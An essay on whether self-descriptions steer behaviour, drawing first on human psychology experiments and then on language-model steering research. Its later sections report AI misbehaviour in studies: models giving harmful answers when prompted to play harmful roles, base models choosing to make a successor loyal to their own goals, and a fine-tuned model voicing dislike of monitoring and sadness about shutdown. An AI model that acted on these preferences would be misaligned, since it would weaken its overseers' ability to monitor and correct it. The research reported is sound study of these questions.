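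People are sometimes right about their reasons and sometimes wrong, but neither shows whether self-models steer behaviour. A person could report her reasons accurately using a part of her brain that only keeps a record, like a phone's temperature log that no program reads. Her self-model could also steer her behaviour even if she explains it wrongly afterwards.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

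Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

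People noticed the swap at the time on 46 of 354 occasions, or 13 per cent. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised the total to at most 26 per cent. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness, and it also occurs with other senses. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, at least half of the swaps went unnoticed.

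People's explanations for the swapped faces were as long, detailed and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features cannot have been why they chose the other one. But some gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. These people were giving a real reason for their choice and had not noticed that it no longer matched the picture.

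The same laboratory later let people choose again between the same pairs, and reported in 2014 that they had become more likely to pick the face they had been tricked into defending. An account that was false when they gave it seems to have influenced their later choice. But thinking of reasons to like a face may make it more attractive, so we can't be sure the effect came from their belief about what they had chosen.

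### The shovel and the chicken shed

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, which after the surgery receives little information about images shown only to the right. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures, a chicken's claw that was visible only to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene that was visible only to his right. He then picked matching pictures from a set. With his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, he chose a chicken, and with his left hand he chose a shovel.

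When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He was right about the chicken but wrong about the shovel, because his left hand had chosen the shovel to go with the snow. He gave both explanations with the same ease, so nobody could have told from his manner which one he had invented.

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, describes another of Gazzaniga's findings. A split-brain patient reaches into a bag with his left hand and has to name what he feels. His right hemisphere can feel that it is a pencil but cannot say so. Sometimes the left hand presses the pencil's point into its own palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the left one learns that the object is sharp and can start guessing. The right one signals with a smile when a guess is close. Gazzaniga suspects that ordinary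 minds are also collections of partly separate systems that hide their disunity by telling a good story.

That may be true, but the evidence from these patients cannot establish it. The patient who chose the shovel invented a reason because surgery had cut the speaking hemisphere off from the real reason. In Ana's brain, the connection is intact, so information about why she refused can at least reach the regions that produce her explanation.

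People with intact brains can also be wrong about whether they acted. In 1999 Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had students share control of a computer mouse with a secret accomplice. Each pair moved a pointer over a screen of small pictures and stopped it about every half minute, while the student heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On some rounds the accomplice forced the pointer to stop on the swan. Students were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word one or five seconds before it than if they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

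Wegner inferred that people feel they have willed an event when a suitable thought comes just before it and they see no other cause. The experiment supports this account, at least when two people share the controls and it is unclear who is doing what. But it doesn't show that thoughts never cause actions, since a feeling of having willed something can be mistaken in some cases and correct in others.

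### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tried to find out whether the wish to move comes early enough to start a movement. Students watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. It becomes visible when researchers average the recordings from many movements, in this case 40.

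In data from five students, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move when none of the 40 movements had been planned, and about 800 milliseconds before it when some had been. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) puts the start of the potential at 550 milliseconds before the movement and awareness of the wish at 200. Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously, but he thought people could still veto them in the last 200 milliseconds.

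The time of a wish is hard to measure. Libet tested his students' accuracy by asking them to time faint pulses to the skin, and found that each had a characteristic error. *Decoding time from space* (2026), a review of the clocks used for such timing, explains that he also believed the brain dates a sensation back to the moment of the stimulus, although awareness of it takes about half a second to develop. If the brain dates wishes in a similar way, the reported time of a wish may differ from the time when the person became aware of it.

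A more important objection is that the students had decided to move before the spot began to circle. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Their earlier decision plainly mattered, since they would not otherwise have sat in a laboratory and flicked their wrists 40 times. Libet's experiment did not test whether that decision had effects.

### Noise that looks like a decision

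Libet assumed that the start of the readiness potential marks the start of an action. In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed that its early part is mostly accumulated noise. In their model, a level of activity *x* changes from moment to moment as follows:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) × time step + random noise

Here *I* is a constant push from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold somewhat above that level, so a random upward drift determines when the movement happens.

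This explains why the average looks like a gradual build-up. Suppose we find every day on which a share price reached a new high and average the prices over the weeks before each one. The average will slope upwards even if the price moves at random, because we have selected only the stretches that ended in a high. Neuroscientists make the same kind of selection when they line up recordings by the moment of movement. Single recordings are much less regular. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), the voltage shifts in the opposite direction in about a third of them.

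*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a test of the model in which Schurger's group sometimes interrupted people with a sound and had them press a button in response. People should respond quickly if their brain activity is already near the threshold when the sound comes. As the model predicted, a slow negative shift preceded the fast responses, and it began well before the sound, which people could not have anticipated. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) replaced the model's noise with a more realistic kind, in which each fluctuation resembles the ones just before it.

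Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked whether people are aware of the build-up of the readiness potential. Students pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but on roughly half the trials a tone told them to stop. They then said whether they had already been preparing to move. In the 20 students whose readiness potentials could be analysed, the voltage before the tone was much the same whether they answered yes or no. A build-up appeared only when the tone came too late for them to stop. Adding those trials to the "yes" trials made a build-up appear in the combined data, which may explain why some earlier experiments linked the potential to awareness.

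Noise may not be the whole explanation. Gavenas and colleagues note that a steady build-up with a different slope each time would produce a similar average curve. If the early potential is not a decision, as both models imply, then the brain had not already decided by the time the person became aware of wanting to move. This removes Libet's main reason for thinking that conscious wishes come too late to start a movement, but it does not show that they do start it.

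Libet's students had no more reason to move at one moment than another, just as the passers-by had no reason to prefer one pair of stockings. Noise is a plausible way to break such a tie. Ana had a year's worth of reasons to refuse, so we can learn little about her from the model unless she was wavering.

### Plans that change behaviour

A better test of whether self-models have effects is to change what people think about themselves and see what they do. The strongest evidence of this kind concerns plans. When Ana gave up smoking, she might have told herself, "If someone offers me a cigarette, I'll say no thanks." Psychologists call this an implementation intention. It specifies a situation and an action, whereas a goal such as "I want to stop smoking" specifies neither.

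In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans, covering many kinds of goal. On average, making a plan improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. The true figure may be smaller, since journals are more likely to publish successful experiments. But the effect is hard to dismiss as a story people tell afterwards, because they form the plan before researchers measure what happens.

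A plan represents what someone will do, so it belongs to her self-model in a loose sense, but it need not describe what kind of person she is. A committed smoker in hospital for a week could make the same plan as Ana and go back to smoking afterwards. These experiments support the claim that plans guide action, but Ana's colleague gave a different explanation for her refusal, that she thinks of herself as a non-smoker.

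### Changing how people describe themselves

In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues tested whether a slight change in wording could get more people to vote. Before an election, they asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". The first phrase invites people to think about who they are, and the second only about what they do. Official records showed a large difference in turnout:

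| Election | People in the experiment | Turnout after "to be a voter" | Turnout after "to vote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |

Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale and reported in 2016 that the difference was approximately zero. Both sets of questions also raised turnout less than a short, ordinary reminder to vote. Bryan's group objected that the new study took place during minor primary elections, in which being a voter may have meant less to people. But in 2018 Gerber's group published a further experiment, conducted in more prominent elections, and again reported no effect.

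The larger experiments give good reason to doubt that this change of wording affects turnout. They are weaker evidence against the idea that self-descriptions affect behavior, because a few survey questions may not change how anybody thinks of herself. Someone who has voted for thirty years already thinks of herself as a voter, and reading the word "voter" in a survey may not convince someone who has never voted that she is one.

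The philosopher David Velleman (2020) collects earlier experiments in an essay in his book *Self to Self*. One is a 1987 study in which people who had predicted that they would vote turned out at a higher rate than average. A larger repeat in 2003 found no such effect. Predicting that you will vote is in any case closer to a plan than to a description of your character.

Two of Velleman's other examples come closer to what we need. In a 1981 experiment, shy people acted less shyly in unfamiliar company after researchers led them to blame their nervousness on something other than shyness. In another experiment, changing how angry people believed they were changed how strongly they retaliated against someone who had provoked them. In both cases, people's behaviour changed to suit what they believed about themselves, which is the hardest of the three conditions for steering. But these experiments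 date from before psychologists routinely repeated one another's work on large samples, so they deserve less confidence than the meta-analysis of plans.

Velleman also admires an idea from the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who thought that some intelligent children keep misspelling words because they have come to define themselves as bad spellers. In Lecky's view, such a child is trying to act like the person he takes himself to be, both when he misspells a word and when he refuses to steal. Velleman thinks Lecky overstated the point, and a child's bad spelling could also be what leads him to think he is a bad speller. But if Lecky was even partly right, a single motive could explain both the child's mistakes and Ana's refusal.

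### Dennett's novelist

Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity, as he does beliefs, and to a character in a novel. There is no fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, because Conan Doyle never settled it. Dennett thinks selves are similarly incomplete, and that people fill in the details as they talk about themselves.

Dennett argues that a fictional character can exist without a conscious author, although novels normally have one. He imagines a machine that writes the life story of a character called Gilbert, beginning "Call me Gilbert". The machine is not conscious and has no self inside it. Dennett then puts it on wheels and gives it a camera. If somebody hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit with a bat in the story. If the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls for help and later sends its rescuer a thank-you note signed "Gilbert".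 We can now interpret the story as being about the robot, but Dennett insists that neither the robot's computer nor a brain knows what it is doing.

In this example the story comes after the events. The split-brain patient's remark about the shovel and the explanations people gave for photographs they had not chosen both fit this pattern well. If all self-description worked like this, Ana's account of herself would change to match her behaviour without affecting it.

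### Velleman's reply

Velleman accepts most of this but points out that a robot clever enough to thank its rescuer could also say, "I'm going into the closet. Don't lock the door." It would then need to go into the closet, or its friends would look for it in the wrong place. A storyteller that wants its story to match its life can change the story to fit what has happened or do what it said it would do.

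In Velleman's version, several programs compete to control Gilbert's wheels. One steers him to the supply closet for new batteries, and another steers him to the library for a book. The storytelling program adds strength to whichever errand the robot announces. Suppose the battery errand has a strength of 5, the book errand has 4, and an announcement adds 2. If the robot says "I'm going to the library", the library wins by 6 to 5. If it says "I'm going to the supply closet", the closet wins by 7 to 4. Either statement would come true if the robot made it, so neither merely reports a decision the robot has already made.

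The announcement has limited power over what the robot does. If the batteries were nearly flat and that errand had a strength of 9, the robot would go to the closet whatever it said. Velleman thinks people's announcements are limited in the same way. Someone who lingers at the office and finally says "I'm going home" may leave because she said it, but she may also have been about to leave anyway, and at other times she says it and stays.

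Velleman concludes that we make ourselves up but really are the people we make up. He also thinks the storyteller deserves to be called the self, because it chooses between competing motives by asking which action would make the most sense as the next step in the story. We can accept that the story affects what the agent does without accepting either claim about the self. As a fictional character, Gilbert cannot turn a wheel, but the sentence about the library is stored in the robot's memory and can affect its motors. In a passage Velleman quotes, Dennett calls the agent's model of itself the most crucial of its mental models. The self could therefore be a fiction, or what Hofstadter calls an illusion, while the representation of it has effects.

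Velleman's robot shows how a self-description could steer behaviour, but not that people work this way. He thinks case histories of multiple personality support his view. Patients reportedly changed their walk, handwriting and projects along with the story they told, which would be surprising if the story only described their behaviour. But Dennett suspects therapists helped to create many of these personalities, so the cases are weak evidence about anyone else.

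Strawson (2004) argues in *Against Narrativity* that there are "deeply non-Narrative people", who can live perfectly well without a story to live up to. This is a serious objection to the view that each of us sees our life as one long story. It is a weaker objection to Velleman's view that we tell many short, unconnected stories, some about only a meal or a phone call. For example, a person with no interest in her life story can still say that she is going home and then go.

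### What Ana says to herself

One of Velleman's examples is close to Ana's case. Someone's hand hovers over a dish of candy, and he says, "No, I won't." He was about to take one and says this because it may stop him. If Ana was wavering when the packet came out, "I don't smoke" could have worked the same way. It would also have been partly a resolution, which is hard to explain on Dretske's theory. On Velleman's account, she can begin describing herself as a non-smoker on her first morning without a cigarette and make the description true by acting on it.

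The words probably came too late to start her refusal, because she was already shaking her head when she spoke. The thought behind them may have come earlier, or she may have used a familiar phrase to explain a movement caused by the smell. Her report can't show which happened, even if it is sincere.

An explanation given after one refusal can still affect the next. When the same colleague offers Ana a cigarette on Friday, Ana will remember having said that she doesn't smoke, and accepting would mean contradicting herself. That could help her refuse, even if her explanation of the first refusal was wrong. She might refuse because she now thinks of herself as a non-smoker, as Velleman would expect, or because she would be embarrassed to change her story in front of someone who had heard it. To separate these two causes, an experimenter would have to change what Ana believes about herself without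 changing what she thinks other people expect of her, but almost anything the experimenter could say to her would change both.

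## Experiments that change a language model's representation of itself

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every number it computes is held in a computer's memory, where researchers can read and overwrite it. They can ask a model the same question twice, change some of those numbers the second time, and compare the answers. Unlike an experimenter who has to talk to Ana, they can do this without changing the conversation, though it is hard to know which numbers to change.

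### How steering works

For each token, the network builds a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes it through dozens of layers that each modify it. Similar inputs shift the list in similar ways, so researchers can look for the shift that goes with a particular idea. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a direction for capital letters. Steering means adding such a direction to the activations while the model is working on something else:

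*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *v* is the direction, and *α* sets how far *h* moves along *v*. A negative *α* moves *h* the opposite way.

Changing a language model's activations along a chosen direction is an intervention, in Woodward's sense, on the activations. Whether it is also an intervention on the model's view of itself depends on what the direction represents. If the direction mixes a self-representation with a cheerful tone, the intervention is ambiguous in the same way as one on total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL even though they affect heart disease differently. A higher-level description in terms of the model's view of itself would then not be a causal abstraction of the network.

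### Representation, report and conduct

Researchers have used steering to support three different claims:

- **Representation:** the network has a state that represents itself, or the assistant character it usually plays.
- **Report:** changing that state changes what the model says about itself.
- **Conduct:** changing that state also changes what the model does in other ways, to suit the state's content.

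Showing that a self-model steers a system requires evidence that it affects what the system does, beyond what the system reports about itself. Suppose an engineer overwrites a phone's battery estimate with a low value, and the displayed percentage drops but the screen stays bright. The display uses the estimate, but the dimming program evidently does not, so the estimate fails the second of the three conditions for steering.

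### Claiming and disowning a text

Much of the evidence about reports comes from asking models whether they wrote something. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tests this ability in a small model from Meta. Shown one text at a time, the model distinguished its own writing from human writing 57 to 66 per cent of the time in three collections of texts, and did little better than chance in a fourth. The base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been turned into an assistant by post-training, could not do this at all.

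They then found a direction that separated the model's correct claims of authorship from its correct denials. Adding it at a middle layer made the model say it had written every text, whoever the real author was, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Removing the direction altogether reduced the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about half to under 30 per cent.

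To test whether the direction simply pushed the model towards saying yes, the researchers also applied it to an unrelated question about people's names. Adding it did not make the model more likely to say yes, though subtracting it strongly had a modest effect. In another test, they steered only the tokens of the text being judged, not the point at which the model answered, and its answer still changed.

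It is less clear what the direction represents. The texts that activated it most were cheery and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. The direction may therefore represent "sounds like an assistant" more than "mine". The two may be hard to separate in a model that has learned only one way of talking.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) reports a similar swing in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Without steering, the model assigned an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Strong steering in one direction raised both figures to about 0.99, and strong steering in the opposite direction lowered both to about 0.05, so in either case the model could no longer tell the two kinds of summary apart.

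G. had built this direction from the model's uncertainty about the next token, without using authorship. Uncertainty could serve as a clue to authorship, since a model is usually confident when it reads its own prose. But the largest effects came from steering the tokens before the summary, which alone raised the figure for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary, whether positively or negatively, made the model deny writing its own summaries. We would not expect these results if the direction supplied evidence about the text. G. concludes that the model's judgement has several causes and that no single direction captures it.

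The work above concerns what models say. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for signs that a model responds to its own text in other ways. Five models read their own and one another's answers, and each was more certain of what came next when reading its own. An internal signal of how surprising the latest token was explains part of this difference. Steering the signal upwards made the model less certain of the next token. The signal therefore affects the model's behaviour, but it represents surprise, and a model could use it without representing itself as the author.

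Explicit reports worked differently. G. and Lindsey sometimes wrote the opening words of a model's answer themselves and then asked the model whether anyone had done so. They could reverse the model's report by replacing the activations stored for the original question. When they split this replacement in two, the part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty had no effect, and the rest reproduced the whole reversal. So the model adjusts to its own text by one route and reports on it by another.

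### Detecting planted concepts

Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they noticed one. When he injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injected thought before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output. When he injected nothing, none of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

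He also planted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers no to, and the model did not say yes more often. Random directions had to be much stronger to produce any reports, and even then produced them in only 9 of 100 trials.

In one failed trial, with "ocean" planted, the model wrote that it noticed nothing and then that the ocean was calm. The concept had affected the model's text but not its report about itself. Nisbett and Wilson's students likewise overlooked the word pairs that had influenced their answers.

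In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in its activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of its own intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. By contrast, the people who defended photographs they had rejected accepted a choice that no earlier preference supported.

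*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines the same ability in models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In 23 per cent of pairs of concepts that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected easily, steering from one concept towards the other triggered detection in both directions. This should never happen if steering triggers detection only by pushing the model towards "yes", because the opposite direction would then push it away from "yes". The model used largely separate mechanisms to notice a concept and to name it.

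How often a model reports detecting something is a poor guide to what it can detect. When the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in a Qwen model that was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms. Models seem to register more than they will report, and what they have read about AI affects how much they report.

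These experiments show that some self-reports depend on the states they describe. They do not test whether a self-model guides a model's behavior, because a planted thought about bread is not a belief about the model itself.

### What else a direction can carry

A direction may change a model's manner of speaking without changing anything it represents about itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) showed how much that manner depends on the chat format, the hidden markers that indicate whose turn it is to speak. He asked eight small models about themselves with and without these markers. Adding the markers raised the share of answers with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 36 to 53 per cent, and lowered the share with talk of feelings or experiences from 15 to 1 per cent. The networks were the same in both conditions, so a large part of their self-descriptions came from the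 format.

Maczan also found a direction for disclaimers in three of the models. Adding it without the markers brought disclaimers back to about the level the markers produce, or higher. Someone who found such a direction without knowing about the format could easily take it for the model's belief that it has no feelings. Keeping the format fixed avoids this confusion, but the results may then apply only to that format. In the model Ackerman and Panickssery studied, the link between their direction and claims of authorship disappeared when they removed the markers.

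Steering can also disturb a network in ways unrelated to the direction's meaning. In the Qwen model, subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered the rate of disclaimers by 10 percentage points, while a random direction of the same size lowered it by 25. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes corrected themselves partway through an answer when steered, but never in roughly 2,500 unsteered trials per model. A steered model's output can therefore include a reaction to the disturbance.

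Steering a model along a single direction can mainly affect how it talks about itself. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) found a direction that made Llama models use more introspective words, such as "shimmer" and "loop", when they described their own processing. Steering had almost no such effect when they wrote code or recipes, and a steered model still refused all three harmful requests it was given. Telling the models that they were mere statistical pattern-matching changed their vocabulary about twice as much as steering did, but these findings are evidence only about the models' reports.

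### Moving a model away from its assistant character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about conduct. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 240 questions in 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and also as the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each role and found that the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the assistant. They named the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

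Steering away from the assistant changed who the models said they were. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering often made the models sound mystical and theatrical.

Lu and colleagues tested the models' conduct with 1,100 prompts that told them to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the request came without a role. Steering towards the assistant substantially reduced the rate of harmful answers. The steered models usually still replied, but with something harmless, such as suggesting a boycott instead of sabotage.

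Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so they also tried a gentler method called activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant end. If it falls below the threshold *τ*, the formula raises it to *τ*; otherwise the formula leaves the activations unchanged. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

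So a single direction affected both who the models said they were and what they were willing to do, and both changed as one would expect if the direction represented the assistant character. But the researchers recorded the activations while the models were answering in character, so the direction may represent a style of answering as well as an identity. A direction for calm, careful replies would also reduce harmful answers, even in a model that had no representation of itself.

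Before post-training, there is no assistant to represent, yet steering the base versions of Gemma and Llama along the same axis made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. The axis seems to have begun as a representation of a kind of person. Post-training may have turned it into a self-representation by teaching the model to be that kind of person, but the steering results would look much the same if it had not.

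The axis also measures only how far a model is from its usual assistant character, not which character has replaced it. Qwen moved about equally far from the assistant when playing an angel and when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Describing oneself as a risk-taker

Answering a harmful request is still speaking in character. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, separated self-report from behavior more sharply. They steered each of four models, with seven or eight billion parameters, the same way when it filled in questionnaires as when it played two games of chance. In one, the player turns over cards for points and may hit a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that is worth more the bigger it gets, unless it bursts.

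They built directions from several kinds of material and counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random directions produced:

| Source of the direction | Changed self-reports | Changed choices in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or other personality traits | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own risky and cautious choices | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |
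| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |

The directions built from personality descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks, even when the steering was stronger. Directions built from instructions seemed to affect both self-descriptions and choices, but much of their effect on choices came from cues about quantity, as in "flip as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed these and other surface cues from the directions, only 32 per cent of the effect on choices remained.

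They also combined a direction that made the models gamble more with one that made them describe themselves as cautious, or the reverse. In 69 to 89 per cent of these combinations, depending on the model, the self-description shifted one way and the choices shifted the other.

This is good evidence that what these models say about their appetite for risk does not control how they gamble. It is weaker evidence that no self-model controls their gambling, because the researchers may not have found the relevant state. The directions built from a model's own choices are poor candidates for that state, because they kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the model switched to the other game. They probably represent something about cards or balloons rather than the model's view of itself as generally bold.

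It is unclear why Lu and colleagues found effects on conduct when Kocielnik and colleagues found none from trait descriptions. How the directions were built does not fully explain the difference, because one of Kocielnik's failed directions also came from averaging activations over a model's answers in character. Lu's models were several times larger, which may matter. Another possibility is that a direction for a character affects whatever the character says, including its advice on sabotage, but has little influence on a choice between numbers of cards. Neither team ran the other's test, so we cannot tell whether this is right.

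### When self-description follows conduct

A model's self-description can match its conduct even if the description has no influence on that conduct. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices. As Kocielnik and colleagues describe the result, such models can come to call themselves risk-seeking. G. and Lindsey add that nobody had told the models about these tendencies. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models that had learned to predict their own behaviour changed their predictions after researchers changed that behaviour.

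In both cases, the researchers changed the models' behavior, and the self-descriptions then changed too. The same could be true of Ana if the smell is what makes her refuse. Training might also have changed the models' choices and self-descriptions separately. Either way, a model calling itself bold and gambling boldly is not evidence that its self-description causes the gambling.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may strengthen an initially weak connection between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. One could test this by training a model on risky choices, steering only its description of itself back towards caution, and seeing whether it then took fewer risks.

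### Changing what the training text says about AI

Researchers can also shape a model's picture of itself as it first forms, by choosing how its training text portrays AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in how their training text portrayed AI systems. For two of them, the researchers added invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves well or badly. These made up about 1 per cent of the text.

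They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, for example whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. These are the rates at which the models chose the harmful action:

| Text about AI | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
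| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. This effect extended to situations that the documents had not covered, and it partly survived post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

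The added documents described AI systems in general, not these particular networks. The models may have learned what AI assistants are like, applied that description to themselves, and chosen accordingly, in which case a self-model guided the choice. But they may instead have learned which ending usually follows such a story, without applying anything to themselves. Choosing between two written descriptions of what one would do is also closer to filling in a questionnaire than to acting. The models in the gambling study changed their questionnaire answers without changing their play, so these results need a test in which the models act.

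*Consciousness Cluster* further trained OpenAI's finished GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. The model also began to express preferences that the training text had not mentioned. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), these included a dislike of having its reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy. Two other models showed smaller changes. Despite the changes in what it said about itself, GPT-4.1 remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks.
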